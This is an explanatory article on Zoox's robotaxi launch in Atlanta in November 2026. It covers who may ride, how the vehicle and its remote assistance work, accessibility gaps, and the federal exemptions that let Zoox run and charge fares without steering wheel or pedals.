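# Zoox's robotaxis in Atlanta: how a driverless taxi service is launched before the public can ride

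## What Zoox started in Atlanta in November 2026

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds and operates robotaxis, which are taxis driven entirely by software with no human driver on board. On Friday, 13 November 2026, the company announced that its robotaxi was driving on public streets in part of Atlanta, Georgia. The vehicle seats four passengers and has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. For now, only Zoox employees and their families and friends may ride in it. Zoox plans to start offering rides to the public in 2027.

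In November 2026, Zoox brought to Atlanta the vehicle it means to run as a taxi. It already had cars in the city, but they were ordinary cars with people at the wheel. Atlanta also already had driverless taxis from Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, which began carrying a limited selection of riders there through the ride-hailing app Uber in May 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). A smaller company, May Mobility, was testing self-driving Toyota minivans in the city that spring with Uber's rival Lyft (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

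### Where the cars drive and who may ride

The robotaxis are starting out near Atlantic Station, Woodward and Home Park. CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* places this area in the northwest of the city, while Focal News' *Driverless Zoox Pods Start Carrying Passengers in Midtown Atlanta* (2026) places the launch in Midtown. Both articles name Home Park and Atlantic Station, so they describe the same launch.

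Zoox calls its Atlanta rollout "this next stage of testing" in the part of the announcement that appears in WSB-TV's *New robotaxi rolls out in Atlanta but not all riders are welcome* (2026). The company expects to add routes and let more people ride over the coming year. Rides seem to have begun, because Focal News reported on 16 November that Zoox had started carrying a limited number of people. Nobody outside the invited group can book a ride.

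Zoox has promised to launch Explorers, its early-rider programme, in Atlanta in 2027. When the programme opened in San Francisco, people joined a waitlist by downloading the Zoox app, and those admitted rode free and gave feedback, according to The Robot Report. Focal News expects an Atlanta waitlist to open "in the coming months" on the same terms. Zoox does not seem to have set a date for opening the service to everyone in Atlanta or for charging fares.

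Zoox told Atlantans that it had been "growing our geofence, fleet size and team" since 2025, but the passage that WSB-TV quoted gives no numbers. Focal News didn't report the fleet size, operating hours or street boundaries either, and it is unclear whether Zoox has published them. Companywide, Zoox had about 100 autonomous vehicles in September 2026, against nearly 4,000 for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*. Unless Zoox has built many more since, Atlanta's share must be small. Without the fleet size and hours, outsiders can't tell whether "driving in Atlanta" means five cars on weekday mornings or thirty cars around the clock.

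### What happens on a trip

For example, a Zoox employee in Home Park could request a car by phone to go to dinner at Atlantic Station, a short ride away. The trip is possible because both places are inside the service area, the mapped zone that passenger rides must stay within, which companies also call a geofence. No robotaxi would come for a trip to a suburb outside the zone, even if the roads were easy to drive.

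Employees may have to walk to meet the car in Atlanta. When Zoox opened its Las Vegas service in September 2025, it picked people up and dropped them off only at a limited number of pre-approved places, according to *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas* (Mathews, 2025). It is unclear whether the Atlanta cars also stop only at fixed points.

During the ride, the automated driving system, a combination of sensors, computers and software, does all the driving within set limits, the most visible of which is the service area. The passenger has no driving controls. The system differs from the driver-assistance features in many private cars. One Decatur resident, Gary Gillim, told Focal News that his own car would "semi-drive itself". In such a car, a person still has to watch the road and is responsible for what happens.

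If a delivery lorry blocks the street and the software cannot settle on a way past, remote assistance staff can look at the situation and advise the car, while the automated driving system goes on doing the driving. Zoox's 2024 safety report, as summarised by Focal News, describes such teams as monitoring the vehicles remotely and helping in difficult situations. After a crash, the vehicle is designed to stop, alert Zoox and put the company in touch with the riders inside.

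Zoox began in Atlanta with a test fleet of ordinary cars fitted with its sensors. Each carries a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel and can take over from the software at any moment. Electrek reported in 2025 that Zoox planned to have employees first drive a small number of these cars by hand to map the roads and the position of traffic lights. The software would then begin to drive, with public rides to follow later. Zoox later described a similar process to WSB-TV viewers, adding that it had used the time to study how local people drive, the weather and the city's infrastructure.

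Reports that Zoox has been "testing in Atlanta since spring 2025" refer to the test fleet. As late as March 2026, Zoox's press backgrounder listed Atlanta among the places where the test fleet was operating, but not among those where the robotaxi was driving (Zoox, 2026). November's step was therefore larger than the small map suggests. A person in the test cars could grab the wheel if the software made a mistake, but the robotaxi has no wheel, so any human help has to come from a distance and Zoox has to be confident in the software before the car sets off.

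### Zoox and its other cities

Amazon bought Zoox in 2020 for about $1.3 billion, according to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026). Amazon said at the time that Aicha Evans, the chief executive, and Jesse Levinson, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, would keep running Zoox as a standalone business. In March 2026, Zoox still described itself as an independent subsidiary, with more than 3,000 employees. That is about thirty employees for each of its roughly 100 vehicles, which suggests that Zoox still puts far more effort into developing its service than into running it.

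Herger (2026), in *Zoox Begins Tests in Atlanta*, counts Atlanta as the fifth city with Zoox's robotaxi, leaving out Foster City, the company's Californian home town, where the robotaxi was also driving in March. Los Angeles followed within two weeks of Atlanta, with Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, reporting on 25 November that Zoox had begun its rollout there by driving the vehicle in Santa Monica, a separate coastal city next to Los Angeles. *Amazon's Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Austin and Miami*, from gentic.news, quotes the company on the rule for riders in those two cities, where Zoox announced its robotaxi plans in March.

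| City | Stage in November 2026 | Who may ride | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Paid service | The public | Hall |
| San Francisco | Explorers programme, free of charge | People whom Zoox admits as early riders | Hall; TechSpot |
| Austin | Testing the robotaxi | At the start, employees, families and friends | Herger; gentic.news |
| Miami | Testing the robotaxi | At the start, employees, families and friends | Herger; gentic.news |
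| Atlanta | Testing the robotaxi, announced on 13 November | Employees, families and friends | CBS News |
| Los Angeles | First robotaxis, in Santa Monica | Employees, families and friends | Hall |

Las Vegas is the only city where Zoox charges a fare and people can ride without an invitation. Zoox opened the service to the public in September 2025, when rides were free. A year later, TechSpot reported that riders were paying slightly more than for a standard Uber or Lyft trip. Zoox added its first airport service that same month (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*).

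Zoox's service is less advanced in San Francisco, although the company's headquarters are nearby. Free rides began there in November 2025, and in June 2026 the company added trips to eight restaurants and several landmarks. It still needed approval from the California Department of Motor Vehicles and the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. "We own the fact that we're taking these baby steps," Carly Wyatt, Zoox's vice president of communications and marketing, told The New York Times, in remarks that TechSpot reprinted.

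These histories are only a rough guide to how long Atlantans will wait. Zoox took about a year to go from free public rides to paid ones in Las Vegas, but for most of that year it lacked the federal permission to charge fares that it received in July 2026. It already has that permission as it starts in Atlanta. The delay in San Francisco is partly due to California's own permits, which don't apply in Georgia. In a March statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026), Zoox said it would begin testing the robotaxi in Austin and Miami, and by November it was doing so. It had not yet moved on to Explorers in either city. Atlanta is now at the stage those two cities entered earlier in the year.

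### The Uber launch is a separate event

Zoox is acting alone in Atlanta, using its own cars and choosing its own passengers. A separate service through Uber began in Las Vegas on Monday, 16 November, three days after the Atlanta announcement. It is the first time Zoox has let an outside ride-hailing platform send it customers, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). Someone who orders an ordinary Uber there may get a Zoox, and Zoox's own app still works as before. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026), lists the Strip, downtown and the Arts District among the areas the Las Vegas service covers.

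When Zoox and Uber announced their partnership in March 2026, they planned to start in Las Vegas that summer and in Los Angeles by mid-2027. The Las Vegas start slipped to mid-November, which is a reason to treat Zoox's other dates, including the one for Explorers in Atlanta, as intentions. The Los Angeles schedule is also tight, because Zoox has only just begun carrying employees in Santa Monica and plans to open a waitlist and then run Explorers before the service becomes commercial.

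Neither Zoox nor Uber appears to have said that their partnership will extend to Atlanta. Their March announcement covered Las Vegas and Los Angeles. When the Las Vegas service started in November, Technopolis News, Kommersant and Singh all reported that Los Angeles would be next, and none mentioned Atlanta. Uber's driverless rides in Atlanta currently use Waymo's cars, under an agreement that ends in January 2028. Uber may want a second supplier in the city by then, and Zoox would be a candidate, but this is speculation.

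Shenelle Wilson, who lives in Home Park, told Focal News that she first mistook the Zoox for a Waymo, then thought it looked more like a ski lift. Waymo adapts conventional cars, so its vehicles still have a front and a driver's seat. The Zoox is a symmetrical box in which passengers face each other. Wilson was unsure about the seating because she would rather face forward to avoid motion sickness.

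## Building a taxi with no place for a driver

Zoox could use the facing seats that put Shenelle Wilson off because it never planned for anyone to drive its vehicle. A robotaxi company has to decide early whether to adapt an existing car, as Waymo does, or design a new vehicle, as Zoox did. In *Amazon's ride-hailing exec wants to 'move people around' in robotaxis* (Rogelberg, 2025), Zoox's Jesse Levinson says designing a new vehicle makes Zoox's unique among its rivals. Waymo also experimented with vehicles without steering wheels but chose to start with ones that had driver's seats (Fortune, 2024).

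### Adapting a car or designing a new one

An adapted car gets to market sooner because it already meets the federal safety standards and a safety driver can sit at the wheel while the software is still unreliable. Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before it took the driver out. Zoox couldn't do that in a vehicle without controls, so it relied on a "more analytical simulation, data-based approach", as Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox can do some supervised testing in its fleet of Toyota Highlanders, but they differ from the robotaxi in shape and handling. Zoox collected its first fares in August 2026, years after Waymo began charging passengers.

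The two approaches are hard to compare on cost because Zoox doesn't seem to have published the cost of a robotaxi. Zoox had to pay for its own vehicle design and factory, while Waymo has been cutting its costs. Waymo's new Ojai vehicle has 42 percent fewer sensors than the Jaguar it replaced and costs roughly $75,000 less, according to The Next Web's *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch* (2026).

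A new design also carries a legal risk, because even a good vehicle may not be approved for paid rides. Zoox needed an exemption from parts of eight federal safety standards before it could charge passengers. Cruise, General Motors' defunct robotaxi company, sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one, as InsideEVs noted.

Leaving out the dashboard and driver's seat makes more room for passengers. The robotaxi is 3.63 metres long, about the length of a Fiat 500, yet it seats four adults with open floor between them.

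The lack of controls matters most when a car gets stuck. In one of the test Highlanders, a police officer can press a red button on the dash and then drive it like an ordinary car, according to instructions from Zoox (2025). Nobody can do that in the robotaxi, and only Zoox's remote operators or its staff at the scene can switch off autonomous mode, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025). If the vehicle can't move under its own power, a tow truck has to winch it onto a flatbed with skates under all four wheels, because even Zoox's staff at the scene can't release the parking brake.

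Under the demonstration exemption granted in August 2025, Zoox ran its cars without charging fares. The exemption required Zoox to have field staff available to send to any vehicle at any time, with a means of moving it to a safe place (NHTSA, 2025). How long a stranded robotaxi blocks a lane therefore depends partly on how quickly those staff arrive. Zoox doesn't appear to publish their response times.

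### The vehicle part by part

The most detailed public descriptions of the vehicle come from Zoox's guides for passengers and emergency crews. Zoox filed nine appendices with its petition for the commercial exemption, but the public copies are redacted because it asked to keep some of the material confidential, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. The docket listed by NHTSA (2026) also includes versions of the emergency guides.

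The robotaxi has two matching drive modules, one at each end, each with a high-voltage battery and a motor unit. It can therefore travel equally well in either direction and leave a dead end without turning round. All four wheels steer. Reflectors change colour to show other road users which end is currently the front, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The direction of travel can change during a trip, so a passenger who picks a forward-facing seat may later ride backwards.

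The robotaxi has two 400-volt batteries beneath the seats, each with 3,456 cells. If one develops a fault that isn't dangerous, the other can power the whole vehicle, but a dangerous fault in either shuts down the high-voltage system. Two separate 12-volt batteries run the doors, touchscreens, lights and airbags, and can keep the doors powered for about five minutes after a crash. Steering and braking have backups too, according to the trade site EVMagz.

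**Brakes.** Federal rules require a brake pedal, which Zoox left out because it designed the vehicle never to have a human driver. Software sends the command to brake, so stopping in time depends on the software as well as the brakes. The vehicle has service brakes and a parking brake, and its motors can also slow it. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026) that the robotaxi's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would work properly.

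**Speed and weight.** The vehicle can reach 75 mph, but the demonstration exemption restricted it to roads with posted limits of up to 45 mph around Las Vegas, 40 mph in Foster City and 25 mph in San Francisco. The robotaxi weighs 2,650 kg empty, and Zoox (2025) reported a maximum loaded weight of 3,000 kg to NHTSA. That leaves 350 kg for passengers and luggage, or about 88 kg per seat.

Zoox's robotaxi has a total of 40 cameras, radars, lidars and infrared sensors, according to The Next Web. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and long-wave infrared sensors detect heat, which helps find pedestrians in the dark. In 2021, Zoox described four lidars, one at each corner, each with a 270-degree field of view, according to an article copied by The Verge Today. Their fields of view add up to three full circles, so about three lidars should cover any distant object. If one fails or a passing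 bus blocks it, others still cover the same direction.

**Airbags and belts.** The robotaxi has no steering wheel or dashboard, where a conventional car keeps its front airbags, so its frontal airbags drop from the ceiling in front of each seat. A horseshoe-shaped ceiling airbag protects passengers from the side and gives the frontal airbags something to press against. Others protect the pelvis and keep debris out of the cabin. In a fast frontal crash, an airbag inside each forward-facing seat cushion lifts the cushion's front edge to stop the passenger sliding under the belt. A control unit selects which airbags to fire based on the direction and severity of the crash, who is sitting where and whether they are wearing belts. The belts can also tighten before a crash, when the collision-avoidance system reacts to a hazard.

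### How the software makes a decision

Suppose a robotaxi in Midtown comes up behind a rubbish truck stopped in its lane, with a double yellow line to the left. An automated driving system generally handles this in stages, although Zoox has published little detail about its own software.

The system first combines the sensor data into a model of the scene. Cameras are good at recognising the truck, the workers and the lane markings, while lidar and radar measure distances and speeds. The software then predicts how anything that can move might behave over the next few seconds. The truck could pull away, a worker could step out from behind it, and an oncoming car will probably keep coming.

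Next, the software compares waiting with crossing the yellow line once the oncoming lane is clear. Waiting is safer for the moment, but it may leave the car stuck and tempt drivers behind to overtake. The software picks a path and keeps checking it against new sensor data as the car moves. If a worker steps out halfway through, the car has to brake or change course without waiting for human advice.

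If the software finds no acceptable path, the car sends a request to remote assistance. Zoox calls this service TeleGuidance and its staff "tacticians".

### What remote staff can and cannot command

Zoox's remote tacticians do not "tele-drive" the robotaxis, the company wrote in a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), who was investigating remote staff at seven companies. According to the letter, tacticians can examine the car's sensor data and planned action, then assess the scene or suggest a path. The software determines whether and how to use their advice.

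The tacticians still have more power than the word "guidance" suggests. Under the demonstration exemption, a trained assistant had to be ready at all times to make any vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. NHTSA also allowed remote driving, which Zoox calls "Rovebot operation", for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle. The letter to Markey didn't mention this exception. The letter and the exemption are compatible if field staff, not tacticians, do the remote driving, as seems to be the case.

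| Action | Who can do it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a path past an obstacle | Tacticians, but the software may refuse | Office of Senator Edward J. Markey |
| Make a car stop or pull over | Remote assistants | NHTSA |
| Open the doors or switch off autonomous mode | Remote operators | Zoox |
| Sound the horn | The software or a remote assistant | NHTSA |
| Steer through traffic during a ride | Only the software | Office of Senator Edward J. Markey |
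| Move a stranded car a short way by remote driving | Zoox staff, in limited circumstances | NHTSA |

Staff in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey were unconvinced by the companies' assurances. Their report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), puts Zoox's worst-case delay between car and remote staff at 333 milliseconds and warns that this might be too slow in a dangerous situation. A car at 45 mph travels nearly seven metres in that time. The delay would be a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but it matters less for advice about a stationary truck, because the software does the emergency braking itself. Zoox also says its cars can pull over without a connection.

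A bigger concern is whether the software would reject bad advice, as Zoox says it would. Waymo says the same about its own software, and has published a video in which its car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is approaching. But federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Software may be better at rejecting a path that leads towards a cyclist than at noticing that a person has misread a traffic rule. This doesn't prove that Zoox's software would make the same mistake, but it is a good reason not to take the company's assurance on trust.

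All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 assistants on duty at a time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Zoox gave no comparable number in its letter. NHTSA should know more than the public, because Zoox had to report every unplanned remote input to the agency each month under its demonstration exemption. Publishing those reports would show whether Zoox's cars were becoming less dependent on remote staff.

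The safety researcher Philip Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote humans for the foreseeable future. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he argues that software based on machine learning will keep failing in rare situations, and that even a car that handles such a situation safely may end up stranded. If he is right, Zoox will have to keep paying for remote staff as its fleet grows, even if each of them looks after more cars.

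### From booking to leaving

Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) covers Las Vegas, San Francisco and Foster City, so the details in Atlanta may differ. A passenger books through the app or, in some places, through a member of staff at the pickup point. On a street, the car's doors open only on the kerb side. The passenger taps "Start Ride" on the touchscreen beside the seat, but the car won't leave until everyone is wearing a seatbelt. If someone unbuckles on the way, Zoox's support staff get an alert and may end the ride.

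The cabin camera records throughout the ride, and staff can watch and listen live when they need to. A passenger who wants to stop early presses "Pull Over" on the touchscreen. Support staff confirm the request over the speaker, and the car stops at the first safe opportunity, which may not be immediate. An emergency button above each row of seats calls Zoox, not 911, so Zoox tells passengers to dial 911 themselves if an emergency is life-threatening.

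At the destination, passengers wait for the screen to show that the ride is over and then use it to open the doors. If the screen doesn't respond, they call support. If that fails too, they can pull one of two emergency handles, at diagonally opposite corners of the cabin, and push the door open.

TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, warned NHTSA that a system failure or collision could trap people inside "without a clear means of escape". The handles partly address that warning, since they work without power. But each row has only one, and an injured passenger may not be able to open the doors, which take some force. Rescuers outside may have to break a window to reach a handle. After a crash, a red light flashes near the handles, and pictures on the outside of the horseshoe airbags show rescuers where the handles are.

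### Wheelchair users and blind passengers

A wheelchair user can ride in a Zoox if the chair folds and the person can move to a seat. The folded chair goes on the floor, and a large one may leave room for fewer than four people. The manual doesn't mention a ramp or a way to secure an occupied wheelchair, so someone who can't leave their chair seems unable to ride. Waymo passengers can request a wheelchair-accessible vehicle in the app, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. Zoox could have designed its car for wheelchairs from the start, so the omission is harder to excuse than it would be in an adapted car.

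Blind people have a lot to gain from a taxi that needs no driver, and the American Council of the Blind (2026) supported Zoox's petition. But the robotaxi relies heavily on touchscreens. Lucy Greco, a blind passenger, accidentally called emergency support in Las Vegas when she tried to read a button by touch, according to Evinced, a company that sells accessibility software. Greco found that Waymo had anticipated her needs better, while she needed some help from others to use Zoox. A user of AppleVis, a site for blind people who use Apple devices, found that the iPhone's screen reader couldn't read the highlighted area on the Zoox app's map, which makes it hard to tell without sighted help where the service is available.

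Waymo's app can sound the horn to help a passenger find the car, and offers three levels of spoken announcements. Zoox could probably match much of this with software and better-labelled buttons. The doorway and floor would be harder to change once the factory is building cars in large numbers.

### What the factory can build and what Zoox has built

Zoox opened a 220,000-square-foot factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025. The plant should eventually be able to build more than 10,000 vehicles a year, according to *Amazon-owned Zoox just opened a 220,000-square-foot manufacturing facility* (Mathews, 2025). Zoox was then building one vehicle a day and hoped to reach three an hour by 2026 and 10,000 a year by 2027, according to *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Production Through Bay Area Facility* (Lambert, 2025).

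A year later, Zoox showed the version it plans to build in volume. The changes were modest, with more padding in the seats, a lighter interior, larger cupholders and a new speaker and microphone at the door. Zoox said it could now build up to 100 vehicles a week. It didn't say how many it would add to the fleet, according to Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*. It is also unclear whether the cars in Atlanta are the new version.

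At its stated capacity of 100 vehicles a week, the factory would produce about 5,200 a year, roughly half its eventual goal. The actual fleet was much smaller, at roughly 50 vehicles in June 2026, according to The Next Web. In July, Zoox recalled every robotaxi it owned, a reported total of 105, over a software fault, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). At full capacity, the factory could build that many in just over a week.

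Building even one vehicle every working day since June 2025 would have added about 275 by the time of the recall. Zoox must therefore have slowed production, kept finished vehicles out of the fleet or retired many. It had a reason to hold back, because the demonstration exemption covered only listed vehicles and Zoox needed NHTSA's permission to add more. The commercial exemption now lets it deploy up to 2,500 a year, which the factory could build in 25 weeks at full speed. TechSpot's count of about 100 vehicles in September suggests that Zoox had not yet begun to expand its fleet under that exemption.

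## Getting permission from federal and Georgia authorities

Zoox needs both federal and state permission to run a taxi service in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides whether the vehicle may use American roads, and Georgia sets the rules for operating a car there without a driver. Getting federal permission took Zoox four years. Getting Georgia's has probably been much easier, because the state legalised driverless cars in 2017.

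### Why Zoox needs an exemption and Waymo doesn't

A manufacturer may not sell a new car in the US, or put it into commercial use, unless the car meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car complies. NHTSA doesn't approve new models in advance, but it can investigate later if it has doubts.

The standards mostly cover a car's equipment, not how well anyone drives it. Waymo starts with cars that comply and keeps their steering wheels, pedals, mirrors and wipers, so it doesn't need an exemption to run them without a driver. Most robotaxis and self-driving heavy lorries on American roads also comply and need no exemption, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

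Zoox and NHTSA were arguing about mirrors, windscreen wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake, according to a Zoox statement to The Washington Post quoted in Understanding AI's *Amazon's self-driving unit just hit a major setback*. The missing steering wheel was less of a problem. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that a car can do without a driver's seat and at least some manual controls.

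Zoox is under closer federal supervision than Waymo because its robotaxi needs a federal exemption to go into service. Waymo's cars don't need one, partly because they still have mirrors, even though no human driver uses them. Zoox left mirrors out, so it has to accept whatever conditions NHTSA attaches to the exemption.

Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its two-seat Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Tesla is betting that the government will remove the rules blocking the Cybercab. In InsideEVs' view, Tesla would need an approval like Zoox's. Zoox also first decided for itself that its vehicle was legal, which led to a long dispute.

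### From self-certification to free rides

In June 2022, Zoox itself certified that its vehicle met federal safety standards. It later defended this as a reasonable reading of the standards, arguing that equipment for human drivers makes no sense in a car that will never have a driver. But InsideEVs reported that NHTSA suspected from publicly available material that the vehicle might not comply, and opened an inquiry. InsideEVs dates the inquiry to 2022. Understanding AI dates it to 2023, which fits its official name, Audit Query 23-001.

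In December 2024, NHTSA concluded that the vehicles did not comply. Zoox still disagreed, but in June 2025 it asked for an exemption to settle the matter, on the understanding that its robotaxis could stay on public roads while NHTSA considered the request. By the time NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption and closed the inquiry on 4 August 2025, Zoox had spent about eight months operating vehicles that the agency considered non-compliant.

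This type of exemption had only just become available to Zoox. NHTSA had used it for imported vehicles, exempting 347 with automated driving systems between 2016 and 2024, according to the exemption letter (NHTSA, 2025). In April 2025, the agency opened the programme to vehicles built in the US, and Zoox received the first exemption for US-built vehicles.

The letter set 28 conditions. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that its cars met all the federal standards, and tell passengers before they boarded that they were taking part in a demonstration. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and met NHTSA to discuss the results. The cars had to stay off the road in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 mph. To change where or how it operated, Zoox had to ask NHTSA first and allow it at least 45 days to reply.

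Zoox also had to tell NHTSA about crashes and injuries within one business day. It had five business days to report less serious events, such as a traffic citation or a car that was stuck in a lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. The monthly reports covered smaller problems that might come before a crash, including system failures, hard braking and lost connections of more than 15 seconds. They also included each vehicle's mileage, so NHTSA could calculate the rate of these problems per mile.

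The public can't easily do the same calculation. NHTSA withheld the letter's appendices and some of its conditions because Zoox claimed they were confidential, and the letter didn't require Zoox to publish its monthly reports.

### The petition and the arguments over it

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the demonstration exemption. NHTSA acknowledged the application in September and then asked for more information about the vehicle, its software and how Zoox would run the service. In March 2026, the agency opened a 30-day comment period with its notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), and received 120 comments. It announced its approval on 30 July, more than eleven months after Zoox applied.

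Supporters argued that the old rules didn't suit the new vehicle. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, wrote that the standards' requirements for mirrors and wipers reflect an assumption that a human is in control, not an objective definition of safety. The vehicle suppliers' association MEMA (2026) argued that the law doesn't demand strict compliance when a different design can be at least as safe. It also saw controlled exemptions as a way to test new technology in the real world. MEMA's members sell parts to vehicle makers, so they may gain from new kinds of vehicle. The American Council of the Blind also backed the petition.

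TTD, the federation of transport unions, urged NHTSA to reject the petition and write a national framework for automated vehicles first. If NHTSA approved the petition, TTD wanted Zoox to report every significant departure from expected performance, including malfunctions, remote interventions and cars clustering together. TTD's members have jobs at stake, but the reporting request is also reasonable on safety grounds. The demonstration exemption already required reports on most of these events, although clustering was not on the list for monthly reports.

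The two sides were partly answering different questions. R Street is right that a car with no driver doesn't need mirrors for one, but that is little evidence of how well the software drives, which a national framework would have to address.

### The legal test and the eight standards

NHTSA can grant a commercial exemption on one of four grounds, if it also finds that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. Zoox chose the ground for designs that are at least as safe overall as a car that meets federal safety standards. It had to show that those standards were keeping such a design off the market.

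NHTSA accepted this for parts of eight standards. It based the whole exemption on equal overall safety, according to its summary of the decision (NHTSA, 2026). Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) lists the requirements the agency waived, and the likely reason for waiving each one follows from the purpose of the equipment.

| Standard | What NHTSA waived | Likely case for waiving it | Is NHTSA changing the rule? |
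|---|---|---|---|
| 103, defrosting | Windscreen defrosters | No driver looks through the glass | Proposed |
| 104, wiping and washing | Windscreen wipers | Same as for defrosters, though the car's sensors still need to be clean | Proposed |
| 108, lighting | Some lighting rules | Software doesn't need switches or dashboard indicators | Planned |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and rear-view requirements | Sensors cover the area behind the car | Planned |
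| 135, brakes | Manual brake controls | Software sends the command to brake | Proposed |
| 201, interior impact | Sun visors | No driver can be dazzled | Planned |
| 205, glazing | Some limits on scratching and distortion of the windscreen | A slightly distorted view doesn't affect the driving | On NHTSA's agenda, according to Sidley |
| 208, crash protection | Rules on where to put airbag warning labels | The usual place is the sun visor, which the car lacks | Planned |

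Most of these waivers look harmless. A windscreen that distorts the view matters little to passengers, and the waiver for standard 208 applies to the position of a label, not the airbags themselves.

The brakes are harder to judge. Axios gives the example of comparing the vehicle's stopping distance with that of a car that has a brake pedal, which engineers can measure by ordering the vehicle to stop on a test track. But excellent brakes won't help if the software fails to recognise a child who runs out from between two parked cars in Home Park, and this test can't show whether that will happen.

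NHTSA acknowledged this gap, writing in a passage quoted by Axios that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. It added that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding whether to grant an exemption. Its finding of equal safety is therefore mainly about the vehicle and does not show that Zoox's software drives as well as a person.

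NHTSA's approach is defensible. The federal standards don't test human drivers either, and states do that before issuing a licence. If NHTSA had demanded proof of good driving from Zoox alone, it would have held the company to a standard that Waymo's cars never had to meet.

Human drivers have to pass a driving test, but there is no federal equivalent for the software. Cathy Chase, president of a highway safety group, told Axios there was "no evidence yet that they're safe", referring to autonomous vehicles in general. Her claim may be too broad, but the exemption doesn't disprove it.

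NHTSA does look at the software to some extent. According to Sidley, it now expects applicants to describe their testing, what their system can perceive and how it handles emergencies. They should also submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. NHTSA can use this information to set conditions, though it has no pass mark for the software.

### What Zoox has to do under the commercial exemption

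The commercial exemption took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 31 July 2028. Its limit of 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period is the most that current law permits.

NHTSA also had to change its own regulation, which allowed commercial exemptions only for vehicles built after the exemption was granted. That would have excluded the fleet Zoox was already running. The agency made existing vehicles eligible through an interim final rule, which applies while the agency can still revise it. Zoox could then start charging passengers without replacing its fleet.

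| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 4 August 2025 to 4 August 2026 | 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Vehicles | Only those on an approved list | Up to 2,500 in each 12 months |
| Fares | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Where and how the cars may drive | Fixed in the letter, with changes on request | Set by Operational Authorizations |
| Remote staff | A trained Zoox assistant always on duty | Trained assistants always available, all located in the US |
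| Weather | No driving in conditions such as heavy rain or snow | No driving in adverse weather |
| Children | Nobody under 8, and under-18s only with an adult | Nobody under 8 without someone accompanying them |
| Reports | Monthly, with quick notice of incidents | Monthly, with incident reports by set deadlines |
| If something goes wrong | NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke permission | The same, and NHTSA can order every car to stop |

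The biggest change is the Operational Authorization, a document in which NHTSA sets what Zoox's cars may do for now. Zoox can start with a limited service and ask to expand it later, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. For example, if Zoox showed that its cars could handle heavier rain, NHTSA could relax the weather limit without requiring a new petition.

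This arrangement suits software that changes every few months. It also moves important decisions from a process in which anyone can comment to correspondence between Zoox and NHTSA. In March, the agency said it would publish any letters that changed the operating terms. If it does so promptly, outsiders will see what has changed, even if they can't object beforehand.

Zoox also has to tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. Its monthly reports cover events such as unexpected lane departures, citations for moving violations and occasions when the automated driving system disengages. Zoox must also report inappropriate stops on roads, according to Carrier Management. It can't sell the vehicles to the public.

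If NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order Zoox to take all its vehicles off the road. Baker Donelson calls this a "kill switch". Morrison, the agency's head, said in the interview carried by Carrier Management that NHTSA could "pull the exemption" over major safety problems. Both powers help only if NHTSA notices a problem in time. With a small fleet, serious crashes should be rare, so the agency will have to learn a lot from minor incidents.

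### How the federal rules may change before 2028

Zoox may eventually be able to build its robotaxi without an exemption. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists proposed or planned changes to seven of the eight standards. It omits Standard 205, but Sidley found that the agency's regulatory agenda covers all eight. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished changing the standards.

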